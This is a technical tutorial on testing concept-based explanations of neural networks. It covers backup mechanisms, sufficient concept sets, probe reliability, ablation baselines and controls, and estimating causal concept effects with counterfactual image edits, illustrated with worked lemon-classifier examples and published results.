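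Many image transformers rescale their activations in the same way, so removing a concept from one of them could make it look as if a substitute exists when it doesn't. The analyst can check for this by keeping the scale at its original value. A standard ResNet50 doesn't have this problem, because its scaling factors are fixed after training.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a systematic search for backups. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Much of the model's prediction of "Mary" comes from three attention heads, and earlier research had identified eight backups for them. When the three main heads were removed, the backups' direct contribution rose from +0.57 to +1.68, and the margin between the right name and the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

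To show that the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but held the backups at their original outputs. The margin then dropped by a further 0.57.

Their method scores each part of the model by how much its effect grows once the main heads are gone:

growth = (size of the part's effect with the main heads removed) − (size of its effect with them present)

They also proved that scores calculated for single parts of the intact model can fail completely. A perfectly dormant backup, such as B in the max(A, B) example, can have the same activation, derivative and removal effect as a part that does nothing. In GPT-2 small, the growth score ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score based on the intact model and 50 percent for guessing. The search also depended on removing the right heads. When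 other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed, the growth score ranked the backup higher only about 40 percent of the time.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something breaks. They argue that the compensating part responds to the main one all the time, in proportion to its signal:

contribution = own + γ × λ

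Here λ is the strength of the main part's signal. It is 1 in normal operation and 0 when the signal that separates the two possible answers has been removed. The constant "own" is what the other part contributes at λ = 0, and γ is the fixed slope of its response to λ. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight, so removing the main signal increases its contribution.

Complete removal can't distinguish a switch from a counterweight. Suppose that B in the earlier example contributes 4 − 0.8A, so that the class score is A plus that amount. The table compares this with max(A, B):

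| Strength of A | Score if B takes over below 4 | Score if B responds in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

The two versions give the same result when A is intact and when it is gone, and differ only in the middle row. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the main signal in steps while four language models judged statements true or false. Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 percent of the response's range. In the GPT-2 small circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

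Gong and colleagues' figures fit this account fairly well. Their backups already contributed +0.57 before any removal, and their response grew as more of the main heads were removed. But the straight line holds only for signals within the normal range, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so these results don't show that every backup works this way. In practice, it helps to weaken a dominant concept in several steps as well as remove it completely.

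These studies all concern attention layers, attention heads, neurons and similar parts of language models. They don't test whether one human-understandable concept can stand in for another in an image classifier. McGrath and colleagues list as an open question whether features also show a Hydra effect. The studies are a good reason to look for substitute concepts, but they don't estimate how common they are.

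### Sets of concepts that are enough for the prediction

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about concepts themselves by searching for two kinds of concept sets. A minimal sufficient set keeps the prediction the same when the analyst erases every other concept. A minimal contrastive set changes the prediction when the analyst erases only the concepts in that set. In both cases, no smaller part of the set is enough.

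The earlier lemon example shows how these sets add to a chart. The contributions were 6 for peel texture, 2 for wedge shape, 1 for the pile and 1 for the green objects. Suppose that the best rival class has a fixed score, so the network predicts "lemon" if the remaining contributions add up to more than that:

| Rival's score | Minimal sufficient sets | Is peel texture necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Peel texture alone; or wedge shape, pile and green objects together | No |
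| 4.5 | Peel texture alone | Yes |

Peel texture has 60 percent of the importance in both rows. In the first row, the other three concepts can together replace it in supporting the prediction, even though the class score is a simple sum. This kind of substitution concerns the prediction, not the class score, so an analyst can find it at the last layer.

Canizales and colleagues translate an image network's activations into those of CLIP, erase concepts there and translate the result back. For some pictures, "harbour" alone was enough for the prediction "ship", and "forest" for "deer". Both concepts are parts of the background, so they are obvious candidates for shortcuts.

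For pictures that a VGG19 network correctly classified as cats, three search methods found an average of 63, 167 and 714 sufficient sets of concepts per picture. All three erased concepts in the same way, but the search that averaged 167 was limited to sets of one or two concepts. The network apparently has many ways to classify a picture as a cat, which fits the idea that concepts can replace one another.

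However, hundreds of sets can reflect far fewer independent mechanisms. If the same concept appears in every sufficient set, erasing it alone changes the prediction. This would be true of "whiskers" if each of the 167 sets contained it plus a different second concept. The vocabulary of 200 concepts may also contain near-synonyms. Sufficient sets with no concept in common are much better evidence of substitutes, so the analyst should look for those.

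The number of sufficient sets also depends on how the concepts are erased. For cars in a ResNet18, one search found 548 sets per picture with one erasure method and 92 with another. To make the search computationally feasible, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the network's output away from its original prediction. They report evidence for this assumption, but restoring a concept that counts against the class could violate it.

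One way to describe a whole class is to calculate the percentage of its pictures that each set explains. These percentages can add up to more than 100 because one picture can have several sufficient sets. The analyst should also report how many pictures at least one listed set explains.

### Mechanisms outside the concept list

None of these searches can find a concept that isn't on the list, but the analyst can measure how much of the network's output the listed concepts don't explain.

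For extracted concepts at the last layer, the calculation is exact. The network's activations are the sum of the part that the concepts reconstruct and a leftover part, and the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. It therefore splits in the same way:

class score = concept contributions + contribution of the leftover + constant

Suppose the four lemon concepts contribute 10 points to the network's actual score of 15, and the constant is zero. The leftover contributes the other 5, so peel texture has 60 percent of the importance in the explanation but supplies only 40 percent of the class score. A chart with an extra bar for the leftover would show this. The leftover can be positive in some pictures and negative in others, so the analyst should average its absolute value.

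The reconstruction error of the activations does not reliably indicate the size of that bar. Using non-negative matrix factorisation, Fel, Boutin and colleagues found large errors on ResNet50 (0.57), EfficientNetV2 (0.63) and MobileNetV2 (0.75), but the last layer may give little or no weight to most of what is missing. A small leftover could also matter a lot if the last layer weights it heavily.

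At earlier layers, the analyst has to run the rest of the network twice, once with the original activations and once with the reconstructed ones. It helps to compare the predictions as well as the class scores. Canizales and colleagues stopped using one of their methods on VGG19 because reconstructing the activations from a few concepts often changed the prediction before they had erased anything.

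If the leftover is large, the analyst can look for missing concepts in the pictures where it contributes most, and can also extract more concepts to see whether the leftover shrinks. A small leftover is reassuring only if the list of concepts is short, because a long enough list of random vectors can reproduce the class score perfectly.

Some bottleneck models have a side channel, a separate path to the output for the information that the concepts leave out. Developers add one when the concepts don't contain enough information for the task. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested such a model on small pictures of clothes, with only eight concepts. The class "T-shirt" depends directly on a single concept, "tops", which also leads to "pullover" and "shirt". A concept chart for "T-shirt" would give "tops" 100 percent of the importance,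 even though "tops" can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover.

The side channel has to distinguish the classes that the concepts cannot identify. Its outputs varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, but hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts could identify. The model classified 92.4 percent of the pictures correctly with the side channel and 57.1 percent without it, close to the 60 percent that a simple classifier achieved with the true concept labels.

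An ordinary bottleneck model, which has no side channel, reached 91.2 percent accuracy on the same pictures. The true concepts support only about 60 percent, so the model's concept scores must have leaked information that the true concepts don't contain. A side channel is easier to handle than leakage because the analyst can measure it or switch it off.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure the concepts' share of the model's predictive power:

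concept channel importance = φ꜀ / (φ꜀ + φₛ)

Here φ꜀ and φₛ are Shapley-style values for the concepts and the side channel, based on how much each improves the predictions. Suppose the concepts alone improve them by 0.6, the side channel alone by 0.8, and both together by 1.0. The concepts add 0.6 on their own and 0.2 when the side channel is already present, so their value is the average, 0.4. The same calculation gives the side channel 0.6. The concepts' share is therefore 40 percent, below the 50 percent that Kalampalikis and colleagues require.

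Randomly switching off the side channel during training raises this share. But the share is averaged over the whole dataset, so a model could score well even if its predictions for one class depend almost entirely on the side channel. An analyst studying T-shirts should calculate the share for pictures of T-shirts alone, then switch off the side channel and count how many of the predictions for those pictures change.

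### Reasons for choosing one class over another

Even when the list of concepts is complete, a concept with a tall bar may raise a competing class's score almost as much as it raises the score of the class being explained, as with the two dog breeds mentioned earlier.

The table extends the lemon example with invented contributions to "orange":

| Concept | Lemon | Orange | Difference | Share of the difference |
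|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peel texture | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Wedge shape | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Pile of round yellow objects | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Green objects on a tree | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |

Whether a concept is dominant depends on the alternative class. Peel texture dominates the lemon score, but wedge shape dominates the decision between lemon and orange. Peel texture could easily dominate again if the alternative were "tennis ball", which presumably gets little support from peel.

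*Contrastive Concept Importance* applies integrated gradients to the margin, which is the difference between two class scores. A concept favours the first class if its result is positive and the second if it is negative. The main example uses ten concepts extracted from pictures of beagles to compare the classes "beagle" and "English foxhound", which a version of ResNet50 often confuses.

One concept that was important in the ordinary beagle chart mattered much less for the choice between beagle and foxhound. Another strongly favoured the foxhound, although a reader of the beagle chart would probably have taken it as evidence for a beagle. Several concepts raised both scores, perhaps because they represent general hound or dog features, and their effects partly cancelled. The network can tell beagles from Rhodesian ridgebacks more easily, and in that comparison more of the concepts raised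 the beagle score with little effect on the ridgeback score.

The paper also checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by removing the two top-ranked concepts and measuring the change in the margin. The contrastive ranking found more influential concepts than random selection did. It also did better than the ordinary class ranking, especially for concepts that favoured the rival. The concepts reconstruct the activations only loosely, so the paper advises caution about the exact values; the order and direction of the effects are more trustworthy than the shares.

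To apply this to lemons, the analyst can find the class with the second-highest score in each picture, group the pictures by that class and make a separate contrastive chart for each group. Pictures where the top two scores are close deserve the most attention, because a minor concept can decide the classification. The analyst should extract concepts from pictures of both classes. Concepts extracted only from beagle pictures may not include a marking that appears only on foxhounds, even if the network uses it to tell the two breeds apart.

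## Testing a concept by changing the model's internal activations

Removing a concept from a network's activations, known as ablation, can also test a single concept. If removing peel texture lowers the lemon score and removing comparable things doesn't, peel texture probably contributes to the score and isn't just correlated with it. The analyst first checks what the concept vector represents, because ablation tests whatever that is, even if it differs from the vector's name. The analyst then removes or adds the concept and repeats the change with controls before interpreting the result.

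### Checking what the concept vector stands for

The usual evidence for a concept vector is the accuracy of the linear classifier, or probe, that produced it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that this evidence is weak. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a standard probe on a ResNet50's activations, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 pictures that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to tell these false positives from other pictures without the object.

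The second probe was trained on pictures that did not contain the object, so it could learn only things that accompany or resemble the object. It still detected the object in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the standard probe and 50 percent for guessing.

The two probes also produced similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. The standard vector for "car" seemed to respond to roads and vegetation, so removing it could lower the score for a car class even if the network mainly uses the road. But some of the overlap may be legitimate, because a false positive such as a bus shares real features with a car.

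A localisation map can reveal such problems. At each position in the picture, the analyst multiplies the activations by the vector's values for that position, sums the products and adds an equal share of the probe's constant. The results sum to the probe's output, so the map shows how much each position contributed to it. Maps for "building" often highlighted the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The more common check, looking at the highest-scoring pictures, was less effective at finding these errors.

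On average, 16 percent of a standard probe's positive evidence came from the object itself. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with random ones, the probe's accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent. The edited pictures were unusual, which may explain part of the drop. Probes trained to match the object's outline reached 59 percent on these pictures, but only 63 percent on ordinary ones.

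One possible remedy is to subtract the part of the vector that it shares with the false-positive vector:

v_cleaned = v − (v · f) f

Here v is the standard vector and f is the false-positive vector, both with length 1. For cars, cleaning the vector made roads and vegetation much less prominent in synthetic images designed to match it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues present this method as a direction for future research, and note that retraining the probe with more false positives as negative examples might work better. The analyst can run the ablation once with the original vector and once with the cleaned one. If only the original has an effect, that effect probably comes from the accompanying features.

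A probe can use features that accompany a concept even when it could classify correctly without them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this for a simplified setting in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. For example, suppose one activation records dimpled texture and another records yellow. Pictures with peel have the values (1, 1) or (3, −1), and those without it have (−1, −1) or (−3, 1).

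Texture alone separates the two groups perfectly, but training tends to produce the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The nearest picture is 1 unit from the boundary with texture alone, and 1.41 units away with equal weights on texture and yellow. The "peel" vector therefore gives yellow as much weight as texture.

Suppose the network ignores texture and classifies a picture as a lemon whenever yellow is positive. Removing the "peel" vector turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), so the network no longer classifies that picture as a lemon. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the network uses peel texture.

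Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm in real text classifiers. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of a concept, so it had no reason to use the concept. They then applied a standard removal method, which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it finds. This should not have affected accuracy. But when the concept and class labels were correlated in the data used for the removal, the accuracy of a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences fell to chance, and the accuracy of two classifiers of Twitter posts fell below 60 percent.

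A probe can seem to find a concept that the network doesn't represent. If the concept and class labels agree in 80 percent of the examples, features that identify only the class will predict the concept with 80 percent accuracy.

A failure to detect the concept can be more informative. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) train a concept detector on a layer's activations. The detector has the same structure as the later layers and starts from their weights. They argue that if it can't find the concept, the later layers can't be using it. The method also works for concepts that no single direction represents. However, a failure is weak evidence if the detector had too few training examples.

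### Removing or adding the concept

When concept vectors overlap, different removal methods produce different activations. Suppose the vector for peel texture is (1, 0), the vector for yellow is (0.6, 0.8), and a picture's activations are 3 times the first plus 2 times the second, or (4.2, 1.6). The table shows how much of each concept remains, calculated by multiplying the activations by its vector:

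| Method | Activations | Peel remaining | Yellow remaining | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4.2, 1.6) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Set the peel score to zero | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Projection | (0, 1.6) | 0 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Projection that preserves yellow | (0, 4.75) | 0 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

Setting the score to zero subtracts 3 times the peel vector. Some peel remains because the yellow vector points partly in the same direction. Projection removes everything along the peel vector:

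a′ = a − (a · v) v

Here a stands for the original activations and v for a concept vector of length 1. In the example, projection removes all of the peel but also about two-thirds of the yellow.

Canizales and colleagues developed the last method for their search for sufficient sets. It removes the chosen concept and keeps the others at their original values. In the example, this requires the largest change, nearly tripling the second activation. The analyst therefore has to choose between leaving some peel behind, removing some yellow, and changing the activations a lot.

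Canizales and colleagues also tested LEACE, an earlier method that uses pictures labelled for whether they contain the concept. LEACE looks for the smallest adjustment that makes the activations uncorrelated with this label:

a′ = Pa + b, where Cov(a′, label) = 0

P is a matrix and b a constant vector. After the adjustment, pictures with and without the concept have the same average activations, and no linear classifier can detect the concept. If pictures with peel tend to be yellower, LEACE therefore has to remove the average difference in yellow too. If the adjustment is made at an earlier layer, the rest of the network isn't linear and may still detect the concept.

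Erasing a concept sets its score to zero, which increases the score if it was negative. In one of Canizales and colleagues' examples, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the prediction, but the countryside score was negative, so it rose to zero. The analyst should check the sign of the score before describing such a change as a removal.

The analyst can also move the activations along a concept's vector, which adds the concept, and record which class scores rise. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured the effect of a tiny step along a "dog" vector on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The step raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 percent of the time and those of most other classes close to 50 percent of the time, the rate expected for an irrelevant concept. At several late layers, however, the dog breeds didn't stand out, even though probes usually find concepts more easily in later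 layers, so it is worth testing the candidate layers this way before choosing one.

### Choosing what replaces the concept

Any removal replaces the concept score with another value, or baseline, which can determine the result. In the earlier lemon example, peel texture had a score of 3 and a weight of 2, so it contributed 6 of the 10 points in the lemon score. Suppose its average score is 2 among lemon pictures and 0.5 among all pictures, and that the best rival class has a fixed score of 6:

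| Replacement for the score of 3 | Points lost | Lemon score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 4 | Rival |
| Average of all pictures (0.5) | 5 | 5 | Rival |
| Average of lemon pictures (2) | 2 | 8 | Lemon |

Setting the peel-texture score to zero tests what happens without any peel texture. Replacing it with the class average tests only the effect of this picture having more peel texture than the average lemon. If every lemon picture scored 3, the average would also be 3, and the replacement would change nothing. A concept shared by the whole class can therefore look decisive when its score is set to zero but irrelevant when the class average is used.

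The class average is a poor baseline for testing whether a concept dominates a class. At the last layer, the average effect over the class is always zero, because losses in pictures with a lot of the concept cancel out gains in pictures with little of it. Zero is a better baseline if a score of zero means the concept is absent. To study how the model chooses between lemons and oranges, the analyst can use the concept's average score among orange pictures as the baseline.

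A concept score of zero doesn't always mean the concept is absent. In the skin-lesion example from De Santis and colleagues, setting the score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" to zero corrected the prediction, but their model rescales raw scores so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation.

Suppose the raw score for the nests has an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 2, and that this lesion's raw score is 3. Its rescaled score is then also 3, because it is three standard deviations above the average. The table shows three ways to correct it:

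| Correction | Rescaled score afterwards | Share of the contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the rescaled score to zero (an average amount) | 0 | 100% |
| Set the raw score to zero (a 50% chance that nests are present) | 1.5 | 50% |
| Set the raw score to −5 (nests almost certainly absent) | −1 | 133% |

De Santis and colleagues describe their change as "zeroing", which could mean either of the first two. In either case, the corrected prediction shows that the original error depended on this concept score. It doesn't show what in the photograph caused the high score.

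### Comparing the result with controls

A drop in the class score is hard to interpret without knowing how much other changes of the same kind would lower it. If the ablation works on reconstructed activations, the simplest control is to run the network on the reconstruction with nothing removed. The concept's effect is the difference between the score after ablation and the score from this control, rather than the score from the original activations.

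The next control is to change the activations in random directions, each time by as much as removing the concept changed them. Projecting out a random direction wouldn't be a fair comparison. In a space of 2,048 activations, it typically removes only about 1/√2048, or 2 percent, of the activations' length, which would rarely affect the output. If the concept's direction were no different from a random one, its effect would be larger than those of 99 random changes only 1 percent of the time.

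Even when the vectors have equal length, a concept vector can easily have a larger effect than a random one. At the last layer, a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the class's weights has about 4.5 times the typical effect of a random direction. Differences between the activations of two randomly chosen pictures, scaled to the same length, are a harder control because they are changes that occur between real pictures.

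Testing correlated concepts is the most important control for telling whether a concept affects the model's output or is only correlated with one that does. To test peel texture, the analyst should also remove yellow, then remove only the part of the peel vector that is at right angles to the yellow vector. If removing that part has almost no effect, the original result probably came from yellow. If removing it produces most of the original effect, yellow isn't a good alternative explanation, although another correlated concept still might be.

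Kumar and colleagues recommend checking the removal method on a model that doesn't use the concept. To test whether a classifier uses a watermark, for example, an analyst could train a second classifier on pictures without the watermark, then remove the watermark's vector from both. Any effect in the second classifier is a false alarm, so the effect in the first counts as evidence only if it is clearly larger.

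Testing several ablation strengths also helps, because it shows how much of a concept the analyst must remove to change the prediction. If peel texture contributes 6 points and "lemon" leads the fixed rival by 4, the prediction changes once the analyst has removed two-thirds of the concept. If the lead is 1 point, removing a sixth is enough. Complete removal alone would not reveal this difference, since it changes the prediction in both cases. At earlier layers, weakening the concept in steps can also help detect backup mechanisms that mask the effect of an ablation.

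Large changes can produce activations that no real picture would. For example, many layers output only zero or positive numbers, but subtracting a concept vector can make some of those numbers negative. The later layers never received such values in training, so their response may not reflect how they normally use the concept.

Extracting concepts, even without removing any, can produce activations unlike the model's real ones. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the distance between reconstructed activations and the closest real ones. On EfficientNetV2, it was 2.44 for principal component analysis, which can produce negative activations, 1.98 for non-negative matrix factorisation and 1.76 for K-means. An analyst can measure this distance before and after removing a concept. If it rises sharply, weaker ablations give more trustworthy results.

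### Separating necessary from sufficient concepts

As in the earlier search for sets of concepts, a concept is sufficient if it can support the prediction alone, and necessary if the prediction changes without it. In the lemon example, removing peel texture leaves 4 points, and keeping only peel texture leaves 6. The result depends on the rival's score:

| Rival's score | Without peel texture | With only peel texture | Peel texture is |
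|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Lemon | Lemon | Sufficient |
| Between 4 and 6 | Rival | Lemon | Necessary and sufficient |
| Between 6 and 10 | Rival | Rival | Necessary |

If all contributions are positive and the rival's score is fixed, a concept with more than half of the importance in a picture is necessary, sufficient or both. It contributes more than the other concepts combined, so if they are enough to exceed the rival's score without it, it is also enough on its own.

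A concept can be necessary without being dominant when the decision is close. Wedge shape contributes only 2 points, but it is necessary if the rival's score is between 8 and 10. A single changed prediction is therefore not evidence of dominance, and the analyst should also report how close the decision was.

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili use the same words for a relation across many pictures. They call a concept necessary for a class if every picture the network assigns to the class contains it, and sufficient if the network assigns every picture containing it to the class. For example, "lab coat" is necessary for "doctor" if everyone classified as a doctor wears a lab coat, and sufficient if everyone in a lab coat is classified as a doctor. They point out that TCAV can't distinguish necessary concepts from sufficient ones.

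A concept that only correlates with the prediction can meet either definition. If all the zebra pictures contain grass, grass is necessary for "zebra" in this sense, even if removing it from the activations has no effect on the prediction. The definitions describe which concepts and predictions occur together, but showing that the network uses a concept requires an intervention.

### When removing a concept changes little

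Some extracted concepts barely affect the output. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, extracted sets of ten concepts from text classifiers. They measured how often the classifier's predictions stayed the same when it worked from the concepts alone, then removed the concepts one at a time. The table shows some of the results for BERT, a widely used language model:

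| Extraction method | Reviews: agreement with all concepts | Reviews: average change per removal | News: agreement with all concepts | News: average change per removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 96.68% | 0.02 points | 99.79% | 0.01 points |
| ConceptSHAP | 95.84% | 0.06 points | 93.46% | 4.44 points |
| K-means | 98.69% | 1.56 points | 86.83% | 7.15 points |
| HI-Concept | 94.53% | 9.47 points | 99.90% | 10.54 points |

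Together, the ten concepts found with principal component analysis reproduced almost 97 percent of the predictions for film reviews. But removing one concept changed agreement so little on average that no single removal can have changed it by more than 0.2 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such concepts merely correlate with the predictions. The concepts may also substitute for one another, which an analyst could check by removing them in pairs or larger groups.

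HI-Concept is Zhao and colleagues' own method. Its training rewards concepts whose removal changes the output, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. When they trained it without that reward, the average change per removal in the news classifier fell from 10.54 to 2.95 points, but agreement with the classifier stayed at 99.9 percent. Removing a concept can therefore have a small effect because of how the extraction method divides information among the concepts, even if the network relies heavily on that information.

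A removal test is also meaningless if the reconstruction doesn't work. For T5, another language model, the ConceptSHAP concepts reproduced none of the predictions on the news articles. Removing any concept changed agreement by zero points, but agreement was already zero and couldn't fall, so this result doesn't show that the concepts were unimportant.

### Testing a ranking with deletion and insertion curves

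The analyst can also test a whole ranking of concepts. For a deletion curve, the analyst sets the concept scores to zero one after another, starting with the most important, and records the class score after each step. A good ranking makes the class score fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts with all the concept scores at zero and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

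With the contributions 6, 2, 1 and 1, the correct order gives a deletion curve of 10, 4, 2, 1, 0, with an area of 12. If a method ranks wedge shape above peel texture, the curve is 10, 8, 2, 1, 0 and the area is 16. The insertion curve has an area of 28 for the correct order and 24 for the wrong one. At the last layer, the two tests give the same information, because the points that remain after a deletion and the points restored by the matching insertion add up to the full score.

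Fel, Boutin and colleagues' proof that some importance scores are optimal at this layer starts from the formula for the class score:

class score = constant + Σᵢ uᵢ (vᵢ · w)

Here uᵢ is the score of concept i, vᵢ is its vector and w contains the class's weights. Deleting a set of concepts lowers the class score by the sum of their contributions, so among all sets of k concepts, deleting the k largest contributors lowers it the most. Removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, therefore gives the lowest possible curve at every step. Any importance score is optimal if a concept that contributes at least as much as another always ranks at least as high.

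Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all meet this condition. They are also optimal on a third test, which removes random sets of concepts and measures how closely the resulting class scores track the removed concepts' importance. Sobol indices don't reflect the sign of a contribution, so they meet the condition only if no contribution is negative. For example, if three concepts contribute 6, 2 and −3, the Sobol indices place the −3 concept second, even though deleting it raises the class score.

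Passing these tests at the last layer shows that the method has put the contributions in the right order, but not what the concepts are. The names don't appear in the formula, so swapping the labels "peel texture" and "wedge shape" leaves both curves unchanged. The proof also holds for any set of concept vectors, so gradient times input would rank even random directions optimally. To find out whether the concept called "peel texture" responds to peel, the analyst has to change the peel in the picture.

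## Testing a concept by changing the input

To test whether a network responds to peel texture, an analyst can take a picture of a lemon, smooth out the dimples and leave everything else unchanged. The edited picture is called a counterfactual input. If the lemon score falls, the dimples affected it. This holds even if the concept vector called "peel texture" represents something else. The test needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models whose activations are visible only to their developers. However, its reliability depends on the edit, and many edits change more than one concept.

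### The causal effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal concept effect, or CaCE, as the expected change in the model's output when a concept is set to present rather than absent:

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(x) is the output for input x, E is the average over inputs, and do(C = 1) means that the experimenter puts the concept into every input, whether or not it was already there. Without the "do", the formula compares inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that don't:

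observed difference = E[f(x) | C = 1] − E[f(x) | C = 0]

The two can differ greatly. Suppose a model gives a class a base probability of 0.2, concept B adds 0.5 to it, and concept A adds nothing. Each concept occurs in half of 1,000 inputs, but B occurs in 90 percent of the inputs with A and 10 percent of those without:

| Concepts in the input | Number of inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 450 | 0.7 |
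| A only | 50 | 0.2 |
| B only | 50 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 450 | 0.2 |

The average output is 0.65 with A and 0.25 without it, so the observed difference for A is 0.40. But A's causal effect is zero, because adding or removing A doesn't change any output.

The correlation between A and B in this example is 0.8. Goyal and colleagues use the same correlation for cars and bicycles in a set of photographs. A classifier may recognise bicycles without using cars as evidence, but its "bicycle" output will still be much higher, on average, for pictures with cars.

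A matched comparison can remove the distortion without editing any inputs. In the table, the output is 0.7 for inputs with B and 0.2 for inputs without B, whether or not A is present. The comparison relies on the 100 inputs that contain only one of A and B, and it corrects only for concepts that the analyst has labelled.

To judge whether a concept dominates a class, the analyst should average the concept's effect over pictures of that class, since adding peel to pictures of ships reveals little about the lemon class. The analyst should also report the mean absolute effect alongside the plain mean.

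The analyst should record the class score as well as the probability. Suppose there are two classes and "lemon" leads by 6 points, which gives it a probability of 99.8 percent. An edit that removes 4 of those points lowers the probability only to 88 percent. The concept looks minor when measured by probability, although it supplied two-thirds of the lead.

### How far correlations can mislead

Goyal and colleagues measured the gap with pictures they could redraw, so they knew the true effects. One network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In its training pictures, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. It learned to ignore colour anyway, and repainting a bar didn't change the network's prediction. The CaCE of colour was therefore zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0, the maximum.

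They also tested two ways to estimate the effect when nobody can redraw the picture. For both, they trained a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code plus labels for the class and the concept. For the first estimate, the autoencoder turns the same random code into two pictures, one with the concept and one without. For the second, it encodes a real picture and rebuilds it with the concept reversed, and they compare the outputs for the original and the new version.

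The table gives some of the results for the bars and for photographs of bathrooms and showers, onto which the researchers had pasted an object:

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Observed difference | Generated pairs | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Red bar | 98% and 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
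| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The observed difference was too large in every row. Colour mattered even when it predicted the class less reliably. In another version, 99 percent of the horizontal bars and half of the vertical ones were red. Guessing the class from colour alone would be right for only about 75 percent of those bars, but the true effect of colour was still 0.39.

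Generated pairs gave estimates close to the true effect, but edited pictures often gave only about half of it. One possible reason is that the code for a real picture still contains some of the original colour, so the edit is incomplete. Another is that the method compares a real picture with a rebuilt one, and the two may differ in other ways. An analyst can check for these other differences by rebuilding the picture with the concept unchanged and seeing whether the output changes.

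The pasted object's effects aren't typical of scene classifiers. Goyal and colleagues chose the two most easily confused classes because networks didn't use the object when the classes were easy to tell apart.

For real photographs of faces, the true effect was unknown, so Goyal and colleagues used edits by StarGAN, another generative model, as a stand-in. When 99 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men in the training set were blonde, the effect of changing hair colour on a gender classifier was 0.52 when measured with StarGAN, 0.59 with generated pairs and 0.51 with edited pictures. The observed difference was 0.75. The agreement between the three estimates is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the edits changed only hair, because generators that learn from photographs can make the same mistakes.

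### Making the edit

CaCE assumes that someone can change one concept without changing any others. That is impossible when concepts exclude each other, as "bald" and "blonde hair" do. When it is possible, there are several ways to do it.

The cleanest edits come from a program that generated the original input and can regenerate it with one setting changed. But the result applies to the program's inputs, which may not resemble real ones. The result also depends on how the program inserts the concept. In the bathroom pictures, the object always had the same size and position, and a network might respond differently to an object photographed in the room. Goyal and colleagues therefore define CaCE relative to the process that generates the pictures.

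Manual editing works well for things that lie on the surface of a picture, such as watermarks, captions and ink. Removing an object is harder, because something has to fill the gap, and the network may respond to a blurred patch or a visible edge. A useful control is an edit of the same size that shouldn't matter, such as filling in a piece of background.

Generative models can change properties that nobody could paint out by hand, such as age. But they also learn from their training photographs which concepts tend to occur together. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows young faces that an earlier method edited to look old. Some of the women gained dark patches on their chins, apparently because age and beards are correlated among the men in the data. If a classifier's output changed for those pictures, either the wrinkles or the patches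 could be the cause.

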